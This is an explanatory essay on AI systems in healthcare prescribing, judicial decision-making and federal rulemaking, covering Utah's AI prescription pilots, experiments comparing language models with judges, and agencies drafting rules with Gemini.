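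The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analyzed the disagreements between the AI and the doctors using a published rating scale, and reported to the office that none carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. After seven months, doctors were still approving every renewal.

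### What a run of clean cases can prove

Suppose doctors check 100 of Nolla's prescriptions and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the first 100 patients may have been lucky. If a share p of all prescriptions contains a serious error, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 3%, the chance of 100 clean cases is about 5%. Statisticians usually treat a result that unlikely as grounds for ruling the rate out. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives, for small rates, a simple rule:

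highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Checked cases with no serious error | Error rate is probably below | When a pilot reaches this number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nolla, before its AI prescribes alone |
| 250 | 1.2% | Doctronic, for each group of medicines |
| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla, before doctors check only a sample |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Doctronic's original plan, before sampling |

A single serious error among the first 100 cases would raise the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

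Nolla estimates that 100,000 people in Utah have acne. If a tenth of them used the app, an error rate of 0.6% would affect 60 people. That may be acceptable if the error is a cream that irritates the skin, but it wouldn't be for a blood thinner, and Doctronic's list includes several. The full review will probably miss rarer errors. If one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong, 500 checks have only a 39% chance of including at least one such case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 checks.

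The rule also describes only the average patient. Suppose 2% of Nolla's users have a different skin condition that looks like acne. The first 500 patients will include about ten of them, and even if the app handles all ten correctly, its error rate for people with that condition could still be as high as 26%. Doctronic's original plan had this problem because it spread 250 patients over some 190 medicines, little more than one patient per medicine. The new requirement of 250 prescriptions per group is an improvement, though a rarely used drug within a group may still get hardly any checks.

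These limits hold only if reviewers notice every error. If tired or trusting doctors notice only half, the limit after 500 clean cases doubles to 1.2%. Doctronic's reviewers also judged renewals on the information its AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem that the patient never mentioned.

A clean record also applies only to the version of the software that was checked. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have found it overcautious. This would spare some patients an unnecessary wait, but the newly approved patients would be the ones the old version classed as doubtful, and the earlier checks are little evidence of how well the new version handles them. Doctronic also hopes to add diabetes and weight-loss drugs, and Nolla is exploring birth control, according to KSL's *Utah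 pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again. The state could prevent much of it by restarting the count after every substantial update.

The monthly sample would catch a bad update if the errors were common. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update made 5% of them wrong, a check of 100 would almost certainly find some, although about 50 patients would already have the wrong cream. A 10% sample misses about nine errors for each one it finds, so if errors are rare, the state will depend mostly on patients and pharmacists to report problems.

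### How AI compares with doctors

AI can already outperform doctors at some diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

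These gaps are large, and the emergency cases make it hard to attribute them to rare diseases. But a simulated patient answers every question from a complete file, while a real patient may forget a medicine, play down her drinking or never go for the blood test. With simulated patients, nobody has to do a physical exam, persuade the patient to take the treatment or notice that she looks worse than last week. Outside the study, a generalist would also refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist.

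The study does expose a weakness in Utah's tests, which measure whether the AI agrees with doctors. Microsoft compared both the AI and the doctors with the correct diagnosis. An AI that is right 83% of the time must disagree with a doctor who is right 36% of the time in at least 47% of cases, so it would fall far short of a 95% agreement rule because it is more accurate. This matters less for mild acne, where doctors presumably make few serious mistakes.

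Agreement on treatment can also hide disagreement about the illness. In Doctronic's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, its AI and the clinicians had matching treatment plans in 99.2% of cases but the same leading diagnosis in only 81%. A better test than either figure would be to follow patients for a few months and see whether their skin cleared or their blood pressure stayed under control.

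### The doctors' objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. The board argued that a renewal is a medical decision, since it lets a doctor adjust the dose and look for side effects or new drug interactions. Without that review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

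The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, but it doesn't settle the board's objection to the last stage, when a doctor will see at most one renewal in ten.

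Doctronic's better answer is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects every time may be more careful than the practice it replaces. Doctors usually have the patient's full record, though, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to it too. The state could test the company's claim by having independent doctors judge a mix of AI and ordinary renewals without knowing which are which.

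The protest changed the pilots. The office removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative in headache pills that can cause dependence, and flecainide, a heart drug that can trigger dangerous rhythms. It also set up a working group with the board. Nolla met the board before winning approval, and a physician the board chooses will oversee its reviews.

The American Medical Association objects more broadly. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own unless it meets the high standards set for humans, and he doubts that it can. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, replies that the side effects of acne creams are mostly redness, dryness or peeling, and that pharmacies already sell some of the creams without a prescription.

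### Patients without a doctor

Supporters of the pilots point to the patients who now get no care. Nolla says that people in Utah wait 61 days on average for a dermatologist and that 11 counties have none. A visit typically costs $150 to $300. The shortage may get worse. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035.

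For these patients, the alternative to the AI may be months without treatment, and a fair comparison has to count that harm too. The argument is strongest for Nolla, whose users don't need an existing prescription. Doctronic can help someone whose doctor has retired or is hard to reach, but not someone who has never had a diagnosis. Its patients must also still see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. In its update after three months, the AI office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had planned to measure most of them in later stages.

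### Who answers for an error

Patients harmed by the AI can still sue. The office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI errors or to self-insure, and it bars them from broadly disclaiming liability in their terms of use. Every prescription also carries the name of a licensed physician.

It is less clear who would lose such a case. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out whether the company behind the AI takes on the responsibility that the signing doctor normally has. In the sampling stage, the named physician may never have seen the prescription, a position Rystrøm and colleagues call a moral crumple zone. The company chooses the software, decides when to update it and earns the fees, so it makes more sense for the company to pay for the software's mistakes and for the physician to answer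 only for careless reviews. Utah could write that division into the agreements while doctors still read every prescription.

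## Experiments with language models as judges

In Utah's prescription pilots, disagreeing with a doctor counts against the software. Judges are a less obvious standard, because experienced judges can choose a different outcome from the one the law points to. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School have twice given a language model a case that other researchers had already given to US federal judges. Both times the model followed the law more closely than the judges did, but Posner and Saran doubt that this makes it the better judge.

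In law, formalism means following rules strictly. A formalist judge applies the rule that covers a case, even if the result seems unfair. Legal realists, who became influential in the US in the early 20th century, argue that in practice experience, sympathy and social context also shape judges' rulings. Some add that this is a good thing, since no legislature can foresee every case.

### GPT-4o and a war crimes appeal

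The first case came from the UN tribunal for the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, adapted a real appeal so that it depended on one easily understood point of law, and gave federal judges 55 minutes to decide it. Across four versions, the defendant was portrayed as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either agreed with or went against an earlier ruling. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question.

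In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) put the same case to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Its rulings changed with the precedent but not with the portrayal of the defendant. Sympathy had swayed the 31 judges in the comparison, while precedent had little visible effect on them. Law students who had decided the same case showed a similar pattern to GPT-4o.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o rule more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would decide, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its answers sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of the work drafted by Anthropic's model Claude and lightly edited by the two authors, concludes that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. A few failed prompts on a single case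 can't establish that, and a later experiment that included GPT-4o is evidence against it.

The finding about judges comes from only 31 people. Splitting them by how they saw the defendant gives groups of about 15 and 16, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 35 percentage points between the groups. Precedent may therefore have swayed several judges without showing up in the results. Spamann and Kloehn also describe the precedent as weak, so a judge could give it little weight without ignoring the law, and GPT-4o may have given it too much.

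### GPT-5 and a car crash

The second case was a more ordinary one, about a car crash. The crash happened in one state, both parties lived in another, and the court sat in a third, so the court first had to choose which state's law applied.

Wyoming uses a rule, which fixes the deciding fact in advance. Its courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard, which requires the court to weigh the facts. Its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties live.

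| Where the court sits | Crash in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Crash in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave this problem to 61 federal judges. The choice of law affected how much the injured person would receive, because the law applied could cap damages. Klerman and Spamann also varied which party seemed more sympathetic. Seven or eight judges decided each of the eight resulting versions.

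In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran ran all eight versions through GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5 chose the legally correct law every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, the judges matched GPT-5 in only two of the eight versions, both set in Wyoming. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

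Posner and Saran tested other models too, and Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* lists their scores:

| Who decided | First released | Followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 92% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | – | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 50% |
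| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 came out only four months before GPT-5, and a test of it alone would have shown performance no better than chance. Newer models have since replaced all those in this table, so the results show what 2025 models could do.

GPT-5's perfect score may partly reflect memorization. Klerman and Spamann's paper had been online since 2021, so GPT-5's training data could have included the case and its intended answer. The task was also narrow, with two possible answers and undisputed facts, whereas a trial judge often has to decide which witness to believe.

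The federal judges in the experiment had 50 minutes, no real parties, and no appeal court that might reverse them, so 48% is not the rate at which federal judges get the law wrong in court. Klerman and Spamann interpret the result as showing how weakly the law binds judges when nobody is there to enforce it.

### Errors or discretion

Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but stress that the judges weren't necessarily careless. A standard gives judges discretion, which some may have used to avoid a result they thought unfair. This is a good defence of the South Dakota rulings. If "most significant relationship" can reasonably mean either state, then GPT-5's perfect score there shows only that it always agreed with the researchers.

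This defence is weak in Wyoming, where the rule left judges almost nothing to weigh. Klerman and Spamann report that about 77% of judges followed the Wyoming rule and fewer than half followed the South Dakota standard. These figures are hard to reconcile with Posner and Saran's overall figure of 52%, and with their finding that the gap between the two states wasn't statistically significant. The two teams probably counted some rulings differently, but by both counts some judges broke a clear rule.

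Their departures give some idea of why. In Klerman and Spamann's 2021 working paper, many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap, which looks deliberate. But the same researchers add, in a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog Conflict of Laws, that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to use the place-of-accident rule instead. That rule prevailed across America until the 1960s, and habit explains its use at least as well as fairness does. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because a judge who simply preferred the law of the accident site would have appeared to follow the law in Wyoming but not in South Dakota.

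Posner and Saran's other argument is that GPT-4o ruled much as the students did, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. Posner asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" when making this argument at a lecture in April 2026.

The comparison is less damaging than it sounds. Law schools train and grade students on applying rules to facts, so students may well do better than judges on a test of that skill. The war crimes experiment is also poor evidence that experience makes judges wiser, because two defendants who had done the same thing could get different rulings on the same point of law if one made a better impression.

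The case for discretion is stronger when following a rule would be unfair. Suppose a tenant files her appeal a day late because the court's own website was down. A strict formalist would dismiss the appeal, but most people would want a judge to hear it. Neither experiment included a case like this, so neither shows whether the judges' departures from the rules would have made the outcomes fairer.

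Judges can also object to a rule without quietly disobeying it. Norton and Rapoport discuss the first experiment in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025). In it, Cynthia Norton, chief bankruptcy judge in western Missouri, says that if the law compels her to create a bad precedent, she will do so reluctantly. She might add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the court above hers to reconsider. The losing side can use that footnote on appeal, but it has no way to contest sympathy that swayed the judge and never appeared in the opinion.

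The two experiments are therefore best read as a case for letting judges depart from a rule if they say so and give reasons, but they provide little support for undisclosed departures.

### Following the law or justice on instruction

Posner thinks models are formalists because of their training texts. Judges write opinions that present their rulings as the product of law alone, and textbooks repeat this idealised account. A model trained on such texts would learn that account and miss what actually influenced the judge's decision.

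Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that instructions greatly affect how language models decide legal cases. Their six experiments used short written cases in which a legal rule conflicted with fairness in the particular situation. The researchers collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all on the market by mid-2025, and compared these with decisions by laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

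People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Katz and Zamir made a model somewhat less formalistic by asking it to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do, but it remained far more rigid than people. Asking for reasons barely changed the models' answers, though it did change people's.

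Extra precedents also had little effect on the models, which seems to contradict the war crimes experiment, where precedent strongly affected GPT-4o. Perhaps a precedent changes little when a model already follows a clear rule. In the war crimes case, the precedent was a large part of the law GPT-4o had to apply.

The results show that the wording of the instruction strongly affects who wins. If a court's software is told to "apply the law", the tenant with the late appeal loses, and if it is told to "do justice", a landlord with a valid contract may lose. Whoever writes the instruction makes a choice for thousands of cases that judges now make case by case. A court that used such a model would at least have to publish the instruction.

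### Human rights rulings and irrelevant details

Courts also decide questions that no rule settles, such as whether a fine for insulting a politician was a proportionate limit on free speech. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested GPT-5.4 on free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They used judgments published from April 2025 onwards because models had memorised well-known older ones, although GPT-5.4 may still have seen some of the newer judgments in training.

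GPT-5.4 read the facts of each case, about 5,000 words on average, then wrote an assessment and decided whether the state had violated the right to free expression. It did this under three sets of instructions. Three senior law students then compared its reasoning with the court's and scored how thorough it was.

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Thoroughness, out of 5 | Outcomes that matched the court's |
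|---|---|---|
| No guidance on how to reason | 3.95 | 18 of 22 |
| An expert's four-step method | 4.45 | 17 of 22 |
| The court's own guide to the right | 4.22 | 17 of 22 |
| Always answering "violation" | – | 17 of 22 |

The expert's method noticeably improved the quality of the analysis, but it matched the court's decisions no more often than answering "violation" in every case would have. The test included only 22 cases, of which the state won five, so it is too small to rank the three methods by accuracy. The result is still a reason not to judge a legal model by how well its opinions read.

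Mismatches with the court aren't all mistakes, since human rights judges often disagree among themselves. But the model had an easier task than the court, because it worked from facts that the judges had already sorted and summarised after hearing both sides, and it got a list of the earlier rulings they had cited.

Irrelevant details also seem to influence models more when a question has no clear rule. A halo effect occurs when one attractive feature of a person or company, such as prestige, influences judgements about something else. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), a small study by a high-school student published in March 2026, tested for this effect and for sympathy with victims. It tested the Instant and Thinking versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model normally answered each question ten times,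 and Liu compared the averages with earlier results from people.

| Detail that changed | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's tablet | Her moral character rises 0.5 points out of 9 | Rises 0.5 to 1.9 points |
| The employer sued for discrimination is prestigious | Damages are 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.0 times as high |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence is 8 months longer | 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
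| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence rises 1.5 points out of 10 | Rises 0.1 to 0.6 points |

The models' answers were thus more favorable to victims than people's were, and usually less influenced by prestige. Part of the gap in damages may be legitimate, because a prestigious firm probably pays its staff more, so they lose more when it discriminates. With ten answers per question, differences of a few months in sentence length mean little.

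The spread between answers is more worrying. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Katz and Zamir found that models vary much less than people, but the type of question presumably matters, because a model is more likely to repeat its answer when it chooses between two outcomes than when it has to name a sum.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model it tested came closer to the judges' average criminal sentence than the judges themselves did. The paper goes too far in treating this as a sign of accuracy. If five judges impose sentences of two, three, four, five and six years, their sentences differ from the four-year average by a mean of 1.2 years. A program that always printed "four and a half" would differ from it by only half a year, but its sentence would be too harsh if all five judges'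 sentences were.

### When every court makes the same mistake

A model that decides similar cases the same way also repeats its mistakes in all of them, as benefits software does. In a court, this repetition makes the mistakes harder to notice and to appeal.

Suppose 1,000 tenants bring the same claim, and any judge has a 5% chance of misreading the statute. If the judges err independently, about 50 tenants get the wrong ruling. They can cite the other 950 rulings on appeal, and a higher court can see that there is a disagreement to settle. If one model with the same 5% chance of misreading the statute decides every case, either all 1,000 rulings are wrong or none are. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but when the model errs, the tenants have no conflicting ruling to cite.

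Appeals lose some of their value in the same way. If each of three judges errs independently with probability e, the chance that a majority errs is:

3e² − 2e³

If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, but three copies of one model that always give the same answer are still wrong 10% of the time.

Real judges aren't fully independent. They attend similar law schools and read the same precedents, and in the South Dakota version of the crash case they tended towards the same outdated rule. When judges are each more likely than not to make the same mistake, a panel makes it more often than a single judge would. If each of three judges has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

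A model's mistake is also easier to undo once someone has found it, because the court can search for every case that the faulty reading affected. A court can't do this when 50 tired judges have each made a different mistake. But officials may not act on a mistake they know about. The Australian government knew of the legal problem with Robodebt for years before it stopped the scheme.

Courts could use several different models to avoid all making the same mistake, but the outcome of a case might then depend on which model decided it. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five systems whether a company should break a contract to take a more profitable deal if it can fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. The systems were giving advice rather than judgments, but if a country bought one of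 them for its courts, that model's leaning could affect how contract cases are decided.

Models can also be inconsistent. Some judges have begun to ask them what words in a law or contract ordinarily mean. In 2024 the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether "landscaping" covers installing an in-ground trampoline, though the answer didn't decide the case. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested questions of this kind and found that changing a question's format could lead a model to a very different conclusion. The models' answers also matched people's only weakly to moderately.

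Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that consulting language models about a word's meaning can't remove a judge's discretion, even if the models become accurate. Deciding whether a pram is a "vehicle" under a park's ban involves a view of the ban's purpose, which a count of how people use the word can't supply. This argument is persuasive for hard cases, but in easier ones, a judge who reports the model, the exact question and several rewordings of it gives the parties more to check than one who relies on a feel for the language.

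### Who signs the decision

Judges already use these models a good deal, mostly out of public view. Surveys suggest that a majority of US federal judges use AI in some way, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. World Journal's *費城聯邦法官試用AI輔助審案 引發疑慮* reports that about 25 judges in and around Pennsylvania have joined a University of Pennsylvania programme that trains them to use AI for scheduling, jury instructions and summaries. In all these uses, AI supports decisions that a judge signs.

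A judge's signature on an opinion doesn't guarantee that the judge checked it carefully. In 2025, a federal judge's office in New Jersey issued an AI-drafted opinion with false information and invented quotations, and one in Mississippi made a similar mistake. The lawyers in the New Jersey case noticed the errors. They were unusually good reviewers because they had read the filings and knew what the real sources said. People without a lawyer are much less likely to catch such errors.

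In February 2026 a federal appeals court responded to a trial judge who had described his use of AI to the Wall Street Journal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes the court's warning, which it took from a senator, that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

In a survey of 1,041 judges by Brazil's National Council of Justice, 84% said they used AI at work, up from 13.3% in 2024. Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* reports that 67.3% of the users have it draft documents and 62.1% never disclose this. About 97% of the judges said they always review its output. Brazil has 83 million pending cases and about 19,000 judges, or nearly 4,400 cases per judge. Even with no new cases, a judge working 1,500 hours a year would have about 20 minutes per case to clear this backlog in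 a year, so many of these reviews must be short.

AI is also adding to courts' workload. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington state judge says that people without lawyers used to file one or two motions and can now file ten in 20 minutes. US federal courts received 62% more civil filings from people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, in the 2025 financial year than in 2019. Chatbots can't have caused all of that rise, since they became widely available only in late 2022. Some courts are now testing AI on debt collection cases to keep up.

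Chinese courts have gone further in using AI in their everyday work. Since 2024, Shenzhen's intermediate court has used a language model to help judges with case files, hearings and draft judgments. Courts elsewhere in China use software that compares a judge's draft with past rulings in similar cases and warns the judge if it differs too much. These warnings make it safer for judges to follow the average, even when they may have a good reason to differ. Judges still sign the rulings, and the Supreme People's Court instructed in December 2022 that AI may only assist them and that they remain responsible for their decisions. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* likewise finds that models have no formal power to decide cases in China or the US. Estonia also has no "robot judge" for small claims, although news articles have reported one since 2019. Its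 justice ministry stated in 2022 that no such project had ever existed.

The closest thing to an AI judge in regular use is in private arbitration, where two sides agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that don't need a hearing. It runs on OpenAI's models, according to Feiner in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, and its developers trained it on more than 1,500 annotated awards from earlier construction cases.

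Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) explains the procedure. Both sides must opt in and send their arguments in writing. The AI summarises the claims and evidence, and the parties can correct the summaries. The AI then drafts a preliminary decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues as the award. Letting the parties correct the summaries is a strength, because they know the dispute best and can catch a misunderstanding before it affects the result.

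A weaker point is that the AI picks the human arbitrator from the Association's list. If it came to favour people who rarely change its drafts, human review would become a weaker check without anyone intending it. A random draw would remove that risk with almost no downside, and the Association could publish how often its arbitrators change the outcome.

Courts and legislators have started to limit arbitrators' delegation of decisions to AI. Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had improperly handed decision-making to AI. California passed a law in September 2026 that forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Having an AI draft the whole decision before the arbitrator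 has seen the case could well violate it, even if a person reviews the draft and signs the award.

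## Language models that draft US federal regulations

Several US federal agencies have begun to use language models to help write rules that govern whole industries. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft its rules with Gemini, Google's language model. The department's rules cover the safety of aircraft and gas pipelines, so a bad rule can kill people.

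### How an agency makes a rule

Congress often sets a goal in law and leaves the details to an agency. The agency's engineers, economists and lawyers draft a proposed rule, with the binding text and a preamble that sets out the reasons, evidence and costs. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the more important drafts. The agency then publishes the proposal, and anyone can comment on it. Before publishing a final rule, the agency has to consider the comments and answer the significant ones, and the White House usually reviews the rule again. Companies, states or campaign groups that object can then sue.

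Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency can lose because it ignored an important part of the problem, or because its explanation contradicts its own evidence. Repealing a rule normally takes the same steps as issuing one. In 1981 the Transportation Department's road safety agency dropped a requirement for cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court overturned the repeal two years later, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

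Federal rulemaking can be very slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent change to the national limit on fine particles in the air. The agency took three years to change one number, and in that time it processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. If a new limit prevents deaths, more people die each year it is delayed, which is a serious argument for faster drafting.

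### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025 more than 100 of the department's staff watched a demonstration of Gemini. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the binding text, which is the part people have to obey. A month later the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set out the plan's goals at a meeting. ProPublica saw notes of that meeting, but other details of the plan come from what staff remembered or had heard:

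| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Gemini needs no more than 20 minutes for a draft rule | Zerzan, in the meeting notes |
| An idea can become a full draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days | Zerzan, in the meeting notes |
| The department wants rules that are "good enough" and is "flooding the zone" | Zerzan, in the meeting notes |
| Gemini can do 80 to 90% of the work of writing rules | One person's memory of the demonstration |
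| The department has already used AI to draft an aviation rule | One employee whom colleagues had briefed |

The notes are better evidence than the memories, but they only record what the department hoped to do. Nobody has published a test of how good Gemini's drafts are or how long staff take to correct them. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

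Several employees thought the plan was reckless. Writing a transport rule takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and earlier court rulings, and some of the department's rule writers have decades of experience. Three people who were there said the presenter wasn't much concerned that Gemini might make things up, because staff would catch the errors. One employee concluded that their job would be to proofread. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department also has fewer people to proofread, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office.

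The presenter called most of what goes into preambles "word salad", which is crude but partly fair. The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), itself a federal rule, includes standard paragraphs on its effects on tribal governments, paperwork and the environment, and each finds no significant effects. A language model can draft such paragraphs from a template, and a lawyer can check them in minutes. But when a preamble explains why a pipeline valve must close within a certain time, an engineer has to work out whether the explanation is true.

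### What has happened since

The aviation rule was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on it, and outsiders may never be able to tell which rule it was. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, argues that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules and readers can't reliably detect it, so people who want to challenge a rule on these grounds don't know which one to challenge (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

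The department's new procedures, which took effect on 27 May 2026, don't mention AI in their steps for drafting and internal clearance. A "regulatory quality officer" must check every rulemaking document for plain language, technical soundness and general quality, and lawyers must check that it has legal support. Other offices then get seven days to comment, and the drafters get 14 days to respond. If everyone uses the full time, commenting and responding take up 21 of Zerzan's 30 days, which leaves the drafters nine days to get the idea approved by a task force that meets about once a month, write the draft and obtain the Secretary's signature.

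The later stages take even longer. The public typically gets 60 days to comment on a significant rule, and the rule normally can't take effect until it has been on the government's published agenda for at least six months. Drafting a rule in 20 minutes therefore does little to speed up that rule. But waiting periods can overlap, so an agency that drafts faster can have many more rules in progress at once. The procedures also encourage more rulemaking, because the department must identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke for each significant new rule.

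Other agencies have mostly started by using language models to analyse public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does this, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Treasury, however, has reported a tool that can identify rules to repeal and draft the documents.

### The plan to repeal half of all rules

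The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, came up with the idea of choosing rules for repeal this way. In a presentation dated 1 July 2025, it proposed using AI to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate roughly 100,000 of them by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration, according to beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, which quotes the Washington Post. Agencies were to finish their lists by 1 September, and DOGE claimed that each could do this in under four weeks (Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*). A White House spokesperson said only that the administration was exploring "all options", according to E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*.

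DOGE had already tried such a tool, called SweetREX. An economics undergraduate developed it, and it runs mainly on Gemini. SweetREX reviewed more than 1,000 sections of the housing department's regulations. According to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, housing staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with the tool's recommendations, and DOGE reportedly used it to write all of the consumer finance regulator's repeals.

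Written reasons are useful when an official overrules a machine, as they would be for Australia's aged-care assessors. But if officials must explain only their disagreements, agreeing is the quickest way to finish their work. The housing department could have removed this bias by asking for a short written reason whether officials agreed or not. It would have needed those reasons anyway, because a court can ask why it repealed a rule.

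Jordan Ascher and John Lewis of Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, noted in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the expected mass of repeals had not yet reached the White House for review. A milder proposal before Congress, a House bill from January 2026, would have AI review existing rules every year and let agencies decide what to do about each suggestion (FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026)).

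### The time that checking takes

How much an agency gains from a fast draft depends on how long its staff need to check it:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + c)

Here h is the share of the original work that staff still do, and c is the time they spend checking the machine's part, as a share of the original work. If Gemini does 85% of the work, the midpoint of the range the attendee remembered, h is 0.15.

| Time spent checking Gemini's part | Rules per employee, compared with today |
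|---|---|
| None | 6.7 times as many |
| A quarter of the original work | 2.5 times as many |
| Half of the original work | 1.5 times as many |
| As long as doing that part by hand | The same number |

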